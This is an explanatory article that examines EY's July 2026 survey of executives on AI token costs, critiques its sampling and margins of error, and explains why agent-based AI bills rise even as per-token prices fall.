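# EY's July 2026 survey of executives on AI value and token costs

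## What EY asked, found and concluded

The EY US AI Pulse Survey is a twice-yearly poll in which EY, a global accounting and consulting firm, asks senior people who work in the United States how much their organisations spend on artificial intelligence and what they get for it. The fifth round, released on 28 July 2026, polled 534 senior leaders (EY, 2026). The main finding concerns tokens, the units of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces and by which providers usually bill. Among leaders whose organisation invests in AI, 82% said it was concerned about token use and the related costs. Among those whose organisation also uses tools that require tokens, 98% said the costs had made it reconsider its approach.

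EY concluded from this that executives are turning from rapid adoption of AI to getting value out of it, because token costs are rising. That goes beyond what either percentage shows. The leaders told EY that their organisations were worried and were reconsidering, but the direction of the change is mostly EY's interpretation.

### EY's business

EY is one of the four largest accounting firms, known as the Big Four. It audits companies' accounts, which it calls assurance, handles their taxes, and advises them on technology, strategy and deals. EY (2025) reported revenue of $53.2 billion for the year to June 2025, including $17.9 billion from assurance, $16.4 billion from consulting and $12.7 billion from tax. Ward-Brennan reported in *EY global revenue hits $57bn* (2026) that total revenue reached $57 billion the following year and that sales of AI services grew by nearly 50%.

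A company worried about its AI bill is therefore a potential client for EY. EY's 2026 white paper *Unlocking agentic value* advises companies to appoint a "Head of Agent Economics" and set spending limits on their AI systems. The web edition also advertises an EY consulting service, EY.ai Value Blueprints. On 29 July, one day after EY released its survey, its competitor Accenture (2026) announced Accenture Tokenomics, a service that helps companies manage their token spending.

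EY seems to follow its own advice. The International Accounting Bulletin, citing Bloomberg, reported that the firm was hiring its own head of agent economics and that in April 2026 it had introduced token budgets for staff in areas of heavy use, such as software development. The budgets suggest that EY believes the costs are real. Its commercial interest is a greater concern for its interpretation of the answers than for the answers themselves, which an outside vendor collected.

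### Tokens, seats and agents

Language models process text as tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones. Software splits the input into tokens, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Providers that sell access to a model charge a set price per million tokens, usually less for input than for output.

Office software has traditionally been priced per seat, meaning a company pays a fixed fee for each user, however much that person uses the software. A thousand seats at, say, $30 a month cost $30,000 a month whether the staff work in the program all day or never open it. Under usage-based pricing, the charge rises with use, which for AI mostly means the number of tokens. Two employees with the same job and the same tool can then cost their employer very different sums, and the finance department doesn't learn the total until the end of the month.

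Many companies now pay both fixed and metered charges for AI. Two years ago, EY writes in the white paper, a company paid a fixed price per seat for a software developer's AI assistant. It still pays for the seat, but now it also pays a metered charge for tokens. Some of this change came from the sellers. According to *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives*, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of AI models, moved some services from flat subscriptions to usage-based billing earlier in 2026, and some firms used up an annual budget within weeks.

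Paying by the token matters more now that companies use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools and their own earlier results. To reach a goal, an agent makes a plan, looks things up, runs other programs, checks the results and may try again, using tokens at every step. EY says that an ordinary chat uses hundreds of tokens, while an agent can use hundreds of thousands in one session.

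The white paper gives the example of a customer-service assistant that answers product questions. In 2023 one exchange cost $0.04. By 2026 the same exchange, which now involved planning, tools and subsidiary agents, cost $1.20, thirty times as much. A company with 10,000 such exchanges a month would pay $12,000 instead of $400. EY says the figures come from its own analysis of deployments it has observed, but it names none of them, so the figures are best read as an illustration of how these additions can raise costs. The figures also don't show whether the more expensive exchange serves the customer better, which a company would need to know before calling the increase a waste.

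### Five waves since 2024

EY has run the survey every spring and autumn since 2024, with a new headline each time.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Published | EY's headline, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 April–6 May 2024 | 15 July 2024 | AI investment is surging, and more leaders see a return |
| 2 | 24 September–4 October 2024 | 10 December 2024 | Investment will stay strong, but leaders see new risks |
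| 3 | 17–30 April 2025 | 29 July 2025 | Investment surges, but understanding and adoption of agents lag |
| 4 | 19 September–16 October 2025 | 9 December 2025 | Companies reinvest productivity gains more than they cut staff |
| 5 | 24 April–17 May 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Executives turn from adoption to value as token costs escalate |

EY's main finding in the third wave was that organisations were spending heavily on AI but that agents were still little used and little understood. Only 14% of leaders said their organisation had fully implemented them, according to EY's *AI investments surge, but agentic AI understanding and adoption lag behind* (2025). About half said their organisation was using agentic AI, "perhaps dubiously", as EY put it in its longer report on that wave, since the term had come to cover almost everything. The same doubt may apply in 2026, when EY names the rise of agents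 as one reason for the new concern with cost.

EY's (2025) headline finding from the fourth wave was that companies were reinvesting their productivity gains in the business. Of the organisations investing in AI, 96% reported some gain in productivity, and only 17% of those said they had reduced headcount as a result.

EY gave no figure on token costs in its releases on the first four waves. The closest figure is from the second wave, when EY (2024) reported, in a passage about energy consumption, that 69% of leaders were concerned about the cost implications of greater AI use. The 82% therefore shows a high level of concern in the spring of 2026, but not whether that concern had been growing.

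EY has described turning points in AI before. In the release on the first wave, EY (2024) quoted one of its executives saying that AI was moving out of "the hype phase". In December 2025 the firm's head of AI consulting, Dan Diasio, saw an "inflection point" at which companies were moving from productivity to growth. The turn from adoption to value is the third in about two years. Each may have been real, but EY sells help with change, which gives it some reason to report one.

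EY published the fifth wave of its survey ten weeks after fieldwork ended. CIO Dive reported that, in the week of the release, OpenAI said it had cut the cost of two of its models, Luna and Terra. The executives surveyed had therefore answered under the older prices.

### The argument in four premises

EY's case runs through the headline and several paragraphs of the release. Taken apart, it has four premises:

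1. Token costs are escalating.
2. These costs make executives rethink their approach to AI.
3. The rethinking moves them from adoption to value.
4. It also moves them from bought software to software of their own.

EY asked its respondents most directly about the rethinking, and the 98% figure comes from their answers. Its conclusions about the other premises follow less directly from the questions it asked.

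EY asked leaders whether their organisation was concerned about token use and costs. As TechInformed pointed out in its report on the survey, EY did not publish what the organisations spend on tokens or what share of their AI budgets tokens take up. A rising bill is the obvious explanation for concern, but an unpredictable bill would also worry a finance chief, even if it were small.

Diasio argued for the turn to value in EY's release, saying that "'AI saves time' is no longer a sufficient business case" when costs are mounting and hard to determine over the long run. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI system saves an employee half an hour of work that costs the company $30 in pay. Under a flat fee, the company has already paid for the system, so every further half hour saved looks like a gain. When the company pays by the token, each use adds to the bill. If the system uses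 $35 worth of tokens to save that half hour, the company loses $5, and it may not notice until the invoice comes.

Saved time turns into money only if the company uses it to make or sell more, or pays for fewer hours. In the fourth wave, few of the organisations with productivity gains had reduced their headcount, so for most of them any financial gain had to come from something other than a smaller payroll. Diasio recommended that companies set priorities about "doing different things, not the same things differently". On its results page for the fifth wave, EY likewise urges organisations to look for goals beyond productivity.

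This is sensible advice rather than a survey finding. EY's release gave no figure for how many organisations had made this shift, and it is unclear what they would be shifting from. Among leaders whose organisations invested in AI, 97% already reported a positive return on investment (the gain from a spending decision minus its cost, divided by that cost) in the second wave, in autumn 2024, and 98% did in the fifth. If those answers are accurate, nearly all of these organisations had found value well before token costs made headlines. But the leaders may have overstated their returns, in which case their other answers about value need the same caution.

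The last premise concerns what EY calls enterprise vibe coding, in which a company uses AI coding tools to make software for its own use instead of buying it from a vendor. Nearly nine in ten leaders at organisations investing in AI said theirs was doing this or piloting it. EY wrote that "fiscal consciousness" was driving the shift, but the reasons it reported from leaders were mostly that bought software no longer met their specific needs and that AI let them build faster. TechInformed also noted that the published results do not establish token costs as the cause. A year earlier, in the release on the third wave, EY had described a similar move towards building custom AI systems in-house and thought that good returns on AI were probably behind it. The newer explanation is also awkward because the coding tools that companies use to build their own software run on tokens too.

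### Scrutiny and acceleration

EY reports that more organisations are "hitting the accelerator than the brakes", a few paragraphs below a headline about "fiscal scrutiny". It found that 37% were reconsidering the scope of their AI rollout by expanding it and 15% by reducing it. More were also speeding up than slowing down.

A company can examine every AI project more closely and still spend more in total, if the examination leads it to drop weak projects and expand strong ones. EY argues for this approach in its white paper. It wants companies to treat spending on agents as an investment to direct, and says that what AI earns matters more than what it costs.

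But the word also suggests restraint, which the 98% doesn't measure. That figure covers organisations that reconsidered their approach to AI in light of token costs, whatever they then decided. It would include one that chose to roll AI out more widely as well as one that cancelled half its projects. A more direct sign of scrutiny is the share of leaders who said that their organisation actively monitors token use and has clear budget limits. That was 64% of those at organisations investing in AI, well below the share who said theirs was concerned.

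Journalists interpreted EY's release differently. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the mood had shifted "from more to enough". CIO Dive reported that token prices were leading businesses to adjust the timing of their deployments, but EY had asked about token use and its costs, and total costs can rise while the price per token falls. TechInformed reported reassessment but no broad retreat from investment. TechInformed's account fits the results best, and The Next Web's is hard to reconcile with them, because organisations expanding their plans outnumbered those reducing them by more than two to one.

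## Who answered, and what the percentages can show

The 534 respondents were senior vice presidents or above from ten industry groups, including health, financial services, private equity and government. An outside vendor, which EY doesn't name, ran the survey online.

### Rank and industry

EY used "C-Suites" in its headline, meaning top executives whose titles begin with "chief". Senior vice presidents usually rank below them, and EY gave no breakdown by rank for the fifth wave. EY's report on the second wave allows a rough estimate of the C-suite's share of that wave's respondents. In that wave, 78% of the C-suite, 88% of senior and executive vice presidents and 83% of all respondents thought that stronger data infrastructure would speed up AI adoption. The shares who agreed that they sometimes felt they were failing as leaders when it came to AI were 47%, 61% and 54%, respectively. Both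 overall figures are halfway between those for the two groups, so the C-suite probably made up about half of the sample.

The mix matters because the two ranks differed by 10 points on one question and 14 on the other. If the C-suite's share rose from 50% to 70% between two waves, the 54% would fall by almost 3 points even if each rank's answers stayed the same. EY also doesn't say how many respondents work in finance or IT, where people are most likely to see the token bill. Other sponsors publish more about their respondents. The claims-management company Sedgwick surveyed 300 executives in October 2025, and its *Survey methodology* gives the number of respondents at each rank, including 43 from the C-suite, and the share from each industry.

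According to EY, the vendor surveyed 500 people in each of the first three waves, 50 from each of ten industries. EY reported the same quotas for the fourth wave. It gives no quotas for the fifth, whose 534 respondents can't be divided equally among ten industries.

Equal quotas give a small industry as much influence on the total as a large one. Suppose private equity employs 1% of the senior leaders in the ten industries, and 90% of them worry about token costs, compared with 50% in the other nine. The true share is then 50.4%, but a survey that takes a tenth of its respondents from private equity would find 54%. A pollster can correct for this by weighting the answers so that each industry counts in proportion to its real share. EY mentions no weighting. If it did none, the percentages from the first four waves describe an equal average of ten industries, which may differ from American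 business as a whole.

Equal quotas give each industry enough respondents for at least a rough comparison and keep the mix of industries constant from wave to wave. If the vendor relaxed them in 2026, some of that consistency is lost. EY says its "audience definitions" stayed the same, but those determine who may take part, not how many respondents come from each industry.

### Which leaders each percentage covers

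Most of EY's percentages leave out some respondents, and many, including the 82%, cover only leaders whose organisations invest in AI. An EY representative said that 99% of respondents came from organisations that had invested in AI, according to CFO Brew's *Senior leaders embrace vibe-coding*. That is about 529 of the 534, so excluding the others hardly affects the results.

The 98% is also limited to respondents who use tools that require tokens, and EY didn't publish how many there were, as TechInformed pointed out. If there were 400, the 98% would represent 392 people, or 73% of everyone surveyed. If there were 250, it would represent 245 people, or 46%.

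| Result | Leaders it covers | Number of leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 82% concerned about token use and costs | Organisation invests in AI | About 529 |
| 64% monitor token use and have clear budget limits | Organisation invests in AI | About 529 |
| 98% reconsidered their approach because of token costs | Organisation invests in AI and uses tools that require tokens | Not published |
| 37% reconsidering scope by expanding, 15% by reducing | Organisation invests in AI and uses tools that require tokens | Not published |
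| 45% with a significant return in cybersecurity | Organisation commits at least 25% of its budget to AI | Not published |

The condition may also select people who are already worried. Every tool built on a language model uses tokens, but a leader whose company pays a flat fee per seat may never hear of them and may answer that the company has no such tools. Leaders who know their tools use tokens are more likely to have seen a bill for them. That would make it less surprising that nearly all of them were reconsidering something, and we could learn less from the result about companies in general.

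CIO Dive wrote that 37% of businesses were expanding the scope of their planned AI projects, but EY's 37% is a share of only the token-using group.

### The margin of error

EY gives a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points for the total sample, at 95% confidence. The usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and for 534 people it is then 4.2 points. If half of all eligible leaders held some view, and the vendor drew many random samples of 534 from them, about 95 in every 100 samples would show a figure between 45.8% and 54.2%. The margin is narrower for lopsided results. For the 82%, with 529 people, it is 3.3 points.

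Small groups have much wider margins of error, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of people. If the fifth wave had about 53 people in each industry, a result of 50% for one industry would have a margin of about 13 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%.

A comparison of two groups needs more room still, since chance affects both:

margin of a difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

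For waves of 500 and 534 respondents, this comes to about 6 points when results are near 50% and just under 4 points when they are near 90%. Smaller differences between waves could easily be chance.

In the third wave, EY reported a "strategic shift" towards building AI systems in-house. The share of leaders whose organisation was doing so had risen from 56% to 64% in a year, more than chance would readily explain. The share whose organisation was acquiring companies with AI capabilities had fallen from 51% to 45%, about the largest fall that chance would readily explain. EY treated both changes as part of this shift.

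In the fifth wave, 45% of leaders at organisations that commit at least a quarter of their budget to AI reported a significant return in cybersecurity, against 32% at organisations that commit less. Because the group sizes are unpublished, readers can't tell whether this 13-point gap is large enough to distinguish from chance variation. The gap would need to be about 10 points if the first group had 130 leaders, but about 14 if it had only 50.

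### Opt-in panels and false respondents

These formulas assume a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The sample then differs from the population only by chance, and the formulas give the likely size of that difference. When people sign themselves up, the difference also depends on who signs up and why, which we can't work out from the number of respondents.

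EY doesn't say how the vendor found its respondents. The survey was online, and online surveys can use either random samples or volunteers (American Association for Public Opinion Research [AAPOR], 2022). An opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers who take surveys for rewards, seems more likely. In the first wave, the vendor surveyed 500 senior leaders, 50 from each industry, in eight days, which would be very fast for a random sample of such busy people.

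OPRE (2024), a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that people join such panels in response to an offer of money or rewards. They register on the panel company's website and enter information about themselves, which the company may use to choose them for particular surveys. Using these panels can lead to errors of measurement, when the answers are wrong, and errors of representation, when the panel differs from the population. For example, executives who take online surveys might be keener on new technology than executives who would never take one.

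The usual margin of error covers neither kind of error. Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose a "total margin of error" for election polls that includes both. It is the square root of the largest plausible mean square error, which is the square of the typical chance error plus the square of the bias (the amount by which a method is off on average). With 534 people and a result near 50%, the typical chance error is 2.2 points. If the panel could also be off by as much as 5 points, the total rises to 5.4. Doubling the number of respondents would lower it only to 5.2, because a larger sample from the same panel has the same bias.

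Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of AAPOR, a pollsters' association, researchers may give a measure of precision for a non-random sample only if they describe the model behind it in detail. At AAPOR's conference in May, the pollster Langer (2026) quoted an older statement by the association that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading". AAPOR hasn't ruled out the margin-of-error formula entirely, since AAPOR (2016) lists it among four common approaches for such samples. But if EY's sample was opt-in, EY should have explained its "+/- 4 percentage points", and it didn't.

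AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) is a checklist of what researchers should publish with their results. EY meets part of it by giving the sponsor, dates, online format, eligible population and number of respondents. Its methodology note leaves out the vendor's name, the recruitment method, the exact questions, and any weighting, payment to respondents or checks for false answers.

The last omission may be the most serious. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) examined a Pew Research Center opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes), and 18% of respondents said yes to at least one. Many false respondents also say yes to whatever they are asked. Before screening, 7%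 of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions. That figure fell to 1% after Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question.

This matters for EY's survey because so many of its results are large majorities in favour of something. Suppose 18% of its respondents were false and all of them claimed to be concerned about token costs. The genuine respondents who were concerned would still make up 64% of the full sample, or 78% of all genuine respondents, so the finding would hold. Small percentages are less reliable, since the same number of false respondents could account for all of the 15% who were reconsidering their AI rollout and reducing its scope.

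Pew Research Center found such an error in an opt-in poll from December 2023, which reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed, according to its *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*.

Surveys of senior executives may attract more false respondents than surveys of the general public, because few people qualify and anyone who wants the reward has a reason to lie. For *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2022) hired a well-known research firm to survey current and former members of the US Army. Only about 7% of Americans had served in the military at the time. The survey asked a question about saluting that any soldier could answer, then asked for details of each person's career. About 43% of respondents got the saluting question wrong. Another 36% got it right but described careers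 that broke federal law or Army rules, and 3% described highly improbable careers. Only 18% of the responses appeared valid.

Respondents also seemed to learn how to get past the screening. In the first round, a wrong answer about saluting ended the survey at once, and 31% failed. In the second round, Bell and Gift delayed the ending so that respondents couldn't tell which question had caused it, and 63% failed. People could more easily lie their way into a survey that only asks whether they are senior vice presidents.

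If EY's sample were as bad as that one, we could learn little about real executives even from the 82% figure. One of EY's results is evidence against fraud on that scale. Only 3% of leaders at organisations investing in AI said AI took half or more of the budget, and the figure would probably have been higher if most respondents had clicked at random. NORC's research review, *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), cites estimates of 15–30% fraud across market research. It also describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks, so ordinary screening may no longer be enough.

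The vendor's name would help a reader judge the risk of fraudulent data. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of eight people over $10 million of fraudulent survey data. Op4G, one of the companies involved, sold bogus data from 2014 to 2023, and its customers included university researchers, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026). The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, has since announced a third man's guilty plea in *Third Man Pleads Guilty*. Nothing connects EY's survey with this case, but Op4G's customers didn't know their data was fraudulent, and EY might not know if it had the same problem.

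Pew says opt-in panels can perform about as well as traditional methods in election polling. An AAPOR task force called them "an appropriate choice" for some research that doesn't need precise estimates, according to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*. But *The Accuracy of Measurements*, which compared American surveys on 50 measures, found that random samples were the most accurate on average and opt-in panels the least. EY's survey is reasonable evidence that concern about token costs was widespread in the spring of 2026, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the true share was 75% or 85%.

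### Evidence for a pivot

EY's headline describes a "pivot" from adoption to value. Measuring a change like that requires asking the same question at least twice. EY's earlier releases have no figure on token costs, and neither do its full reports on the second and third waves. It also published no earlier figure for how many organisations put value ahead of adoption. A first measurement in 2026 can't show a pivot, though it can serve as a baseline for the next wave.

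The 98% is some evidence of change, since these leaders were reporting from memory that their organisations had reconsidered their approach. But the question, as EY describes it, already presents token costs as the cause, so a leader whose organisation was reconsidering mainly for other reasons might still say yes.

EY's repeated measurements suggest gradual growth in large AI investments. Among leaders whose organisations invest in AI, the share with $10 million or more invested in it was 16% in the first wave, 19% in the second, 21% in the third and 23% in the fifth. No single increase is large enough to rule out chance, but the 7-point rise from the first wave to the fifth is.

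Comparisons between EY's surveys need care because, as TechInformed noted, EY doesn't say it followed the same people or organisations. In spring 2025, 35% of leaders expected their organisations to be spending $10 million or more within a year, but in 2026 only 23% reported spending that much. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but both missed plans and a different mix of companies could have contributed to it.

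EY says its tracking questions haven't changed, but its releases describe them differently. In the fourth wave, it reported that 3% of respondents investing in AI spent half or more of their "total IT budget" on it. In the fifth, it again reported 3%, but this time for those spending half or more of their "total budget". Most companies spend far more on other things than on IT, so half the total budget is a much larger sum than half the IT budget. Either the question changed or EY described it wrongly in one of the releases.

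The ten-week gap before publication also matters because AI "moves the goal posts every six weeks", as CIO Dive quoted Diasio saying. In June, for example, Oracle and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced product changes to help customers manage costs.

### EY's interest in the answers

EY sells advice on both AI costs and AI governance, meaning the rules and controls a company sets for its use of AI. The outside vendor only partly protects against bias, because a sponsor can still influence a survey by choosing the questions and which results to promote.

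EY reported that 93% of leaders at organisations investing in AI say organisations need "the proper governance framework" to let employees safely build software with AI. Few executives would oppose a proper framework for safety, so the question was unlikely to produce a low number. Pew warns that people tend to agree with such statements when they are unsure, even when no fraud is involved. In the release, EY followed the 93% figure with a quote from the head of its Americas risk consulting business on the need for robust governance.

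EY did publish results that don't fit its story. Besides the figures on expansion, it reported that 72% faced challenges that slowed their in-house AI-built software. TechInformed found in the published results that the share of leaders whose organisations were focusing AI investment on off-the-shelf products had risen from 56% in 2025 to 66%, although EY described a shift away from off-the-shelf business software in its release. A firm that wanted only to sell its services could have withheld these figures, so their publication is a reason to trust the numbers more than the headline.

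## Why AI bills rise while token prices fall

The first premise in EY's case, that token costs are escalating, holds for the total that many companies pay but mostly fails for the price of a token. "Token cost" can mean either, or something in between. The token price is what a provider charges per million tokens. The tokens per task are all the tokens a model reads and writes to finish one piece of work. The token bill is what a company pays in total:

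token bill = token price × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose the price per token halves, but an agent uses ten times as many tokens per task as the chatbot it replaced, and staff give it twice as many tasks. The bill is then ½ × 10 × 2 = 10 times as large.

An AI invoice has more than one token price. For example, OpenAI's rate card for ChatGPT Enterprise lists one rate for input, a much lower rate for input the model has recently processed, and the highest rate for output. OpenAI bills the sum of the three amounts.

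The consulting firm Bain found that the cost of tokens fell by half between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number consumed grew 4.5 times, which implies that spending rose 2.25 times. Bain doesn't say how much of the growth came from heavier tasks and how much from more tasks. Even after more than doubling in a year, a token bill can be small next to payroll. Bain estimates that in software engineering, the field furthest along, companies spend only 1% to 2% as much on tokens as on staff.

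### How an agent's input adds up

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step of a task, an agent's software sends the model the whole history: the instructions, the tool descriptions, every file the agent has opened and every reply so far. The model reads all of this and chooses an action, such as running a test. The software then adds the result to the history and sends the longer version for the next step.

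Say the history starts at C tokens and each step adds k. The first step reads C tokens, the second C + k, the third C + 2k, and the nth C + (n − 1)k. Over n steps, the model reads

input tokens = nC + kn(n − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a long task costs far more than a short one. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at each step and finishes after 50 steps reads 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million tokens in total, although the history is only 108,000 tokens long at the last step. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, that costs $8.85. If the agent needed 100 steps, it would read 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many.

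Most of this is rereading, which providers have made cheap through prompt caching. They keep the results of processing the history for a while and reuse them at the next step. In the example, 108,000 tokens are new (10,000 at the start and 2,000 at each of the 49 later steps), and the other 2.842 million are repeats. If reused input costs a tenth of the normal price, the new tokens cost $0.324 and the repeats $0.853, for a total of about $1.18. Caching cuts the cost by 87%, but repeats still account for almost three quarters of what remains.

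According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company adds 25% to the input price of tokens it stores for five minutes and doubles the price of those it stores for an hour. With the 25% surcharge, the example would cost $1.26. If the agent sits idle until the stored copy expires, perhaps while waiting for someone's approval, the company charges at least the full price for the entire history at the next step.

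The formula also leaves out the cost of the tokens the model writes. If the model wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, it would write 25,000 in all, adding about $0.38 at $15 per million.

### Agents on 500 coding problems

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in practice in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects, with tests that show whether a fix works. Each model attempted each problem four times using the same agent software, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

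On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a problem as a model used in a chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as in a single-turn reasoning exercise. Input tokens were the main cost, even with caching. The researchers say input grows exponentially, though the formula above suggests the growth is closer to quadratic.

When they broke down Claude Sonnet 4.5's token use, reused input was the largest item by both token count and cost in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks, even though it was the cheapest kind of token. In the run they traced step by step, this cost rose gradually as the history grew. Sudden jumps came when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote long scripts.

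Even when the same agent worked on the same problem, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Experts' difficulty ratings predicted the cost poorly. About 7% of the problems they expected a programmer to fix in under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

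The more expensive runs mostly didn't give better results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. These results don't show that a spending cap would be harmless, because getting stuck makes an agent use more tokens, and some of the expensive runs did eventually succeed.

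Token use also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The ranking stayed much the same on the 230 problems that every model solved, so the gap wasn't simply due to some models attempting harder problems. On the 100 problems that no model solved, agents tended to keep working instead of stopping early. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on these than on the problems every model solved, while the increase for the two GPT models was under half a million. Under usage-based pricing, customers pay for failed attempts too.

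Finally, the researchers asked each model to estimate its own token use after it had looked through the code but before it started the task. The highest correlation between estimates and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation. All the models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates cost about a third as much as the task itself, and those of two older versions cost more than twice as much as the task.

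If a company runs 10,000 similar tasks a month, chance differences between runs will largely cancel, and the monthly total may be fairly stable. But the effect of a change to every task, such as a new model or longer instructions, won't cancel.

Coding agents are probably among the heaviest users of tokens, so the factor of 1,200 may not apply to other work. An agent that looks up a customer's order, for example, has much less to read than one that searches a large codebase. In TechNewsWorld's *AI Costs Continue to Rise Despite Falling Token Prices*, the investment banker Jeff Barrington put the increase from a single prompt to an agent at 5 to 30 times, and Jon Knisley of the automation company Abbyy put it at 10 to 100 times. Neither gave a measurement to support his figure.

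### McKinsey's six drivers

McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* lists six reasons why agents' bills rise even though tokens get cheaper:

1. Agents resend earlier context at each step.
2. Checking and repairing an answer costs more than producing the first version, and takes about 60% of the cost of a task.
3. Agents may take different routes through the same task, so its cost varies.
4. Companies use expensive reasoning for simple jobs.
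5. The way agents divide up work and call tools can multiply the cost without improving the result.
6. Badly organised information takes more tokens to process, as does text in languages other than English.

All of these, except perhaps the fourth, increase the number of tokens per task. The fourth can also raise the price per token if the company picks a premium model. The list is useful, but McKinsey overstates the third item. It says the cost of the same programming task can vary by a factor of 30, which is the extreme that Bai and colleagues found, and leaves out the typical factor of two. Later in the article, McKinsey applies the factor of 30 to "the same task" in general. A company that took this as normal would budget far too much for most tasks.

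McKinsey also suggests that charging by the token gave providers a reason to make answers longer. Providers do have that incentive, but they also compete for customers who watch their bills. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, advertises that the two new models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

### Newer models

Providers have since replaced the models that Bai and colleagues tested, and some newer models use tokens much more efficiently. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model, in November 2026. The company reported that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

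Lower prices explain only part of that saving. OpenAI cut its input and output prices by 20% and its price for reused input by 60%. Even if the entire cost had come from reused input, the price cuts alone would have reduced it only to 40% of its earlier level. The cost fell to less than a third, so the new model must also have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test, at 5% of the cost. Both models have the same list prices, $8 per million tokens for input and $40 for output, and Anthropic charges less for reused input, so nearly all of the twentyfold difference must come from the number of tokens used. OpenAI chose which results to publicise, and Newsroom America notes that Claude's results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model. But even a gap a quarter as large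 would matter far more to a customer than the 20% price cuts both companies had made.

Customers can also change the number of tokens per task, sometimes without realising it. Many models now have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Providers bill this reasoning as output. OpenAI says in its rate card that raising the effort doesn't change the price per token but can increase the total cost.

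The programmer Simon Willison gives a small example in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). He asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and records what the drawing costs.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢ | 11.55¢ | −37% |
| Extra high | 33.85¢ | 17.70¢ | −48% |
| Maximum | 63.21¢ | 88.71¢ | +40% |

At the two lower settings, the new model was cheaper by much more than its price cut. At the maximum, it cost 40% more than its predecessor and almost eight times as much as at the high setting. Each figure comes from a single drawing, and another attempt might cost a very different amount. Still, whether a new model saves tokens can depend on the setting its user chooses, which may help reconcile OpenAI's figures with a remark by Edward Rothschild of the software company Adronite. He told TechNewsWorld that newer models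 often use more tokens than older ones, even on tasks the older ones could already do.

The number of tokens in a given text can also vary between models. Anthropic changed how its models split text, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, and says the new method may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. At an unchanged token price, a company could pay up to 35% more to have a model process the same contract. Even with a 20% price cut, it could pay up to 8% more (0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08).

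### Token prices in late 2026

The table gives standard list prices per million tokens at the beginning of December 2026. The last column shows the input cost of the 50-step example above at those prices, excluding any charge for storing the input.

| Model | Provider | Input | Reused input | Output | Input for 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2.00 |
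| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $0.75 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.06 |
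| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.04 |

The prices come from Anthropic's price list, from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and an earlier OpenAI list that includes Luna, and from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The most expensive models cost 80 times as much per token as the cheapest. The last column assumes that every model takes the same 50 steps, which they wouldn't in reality.

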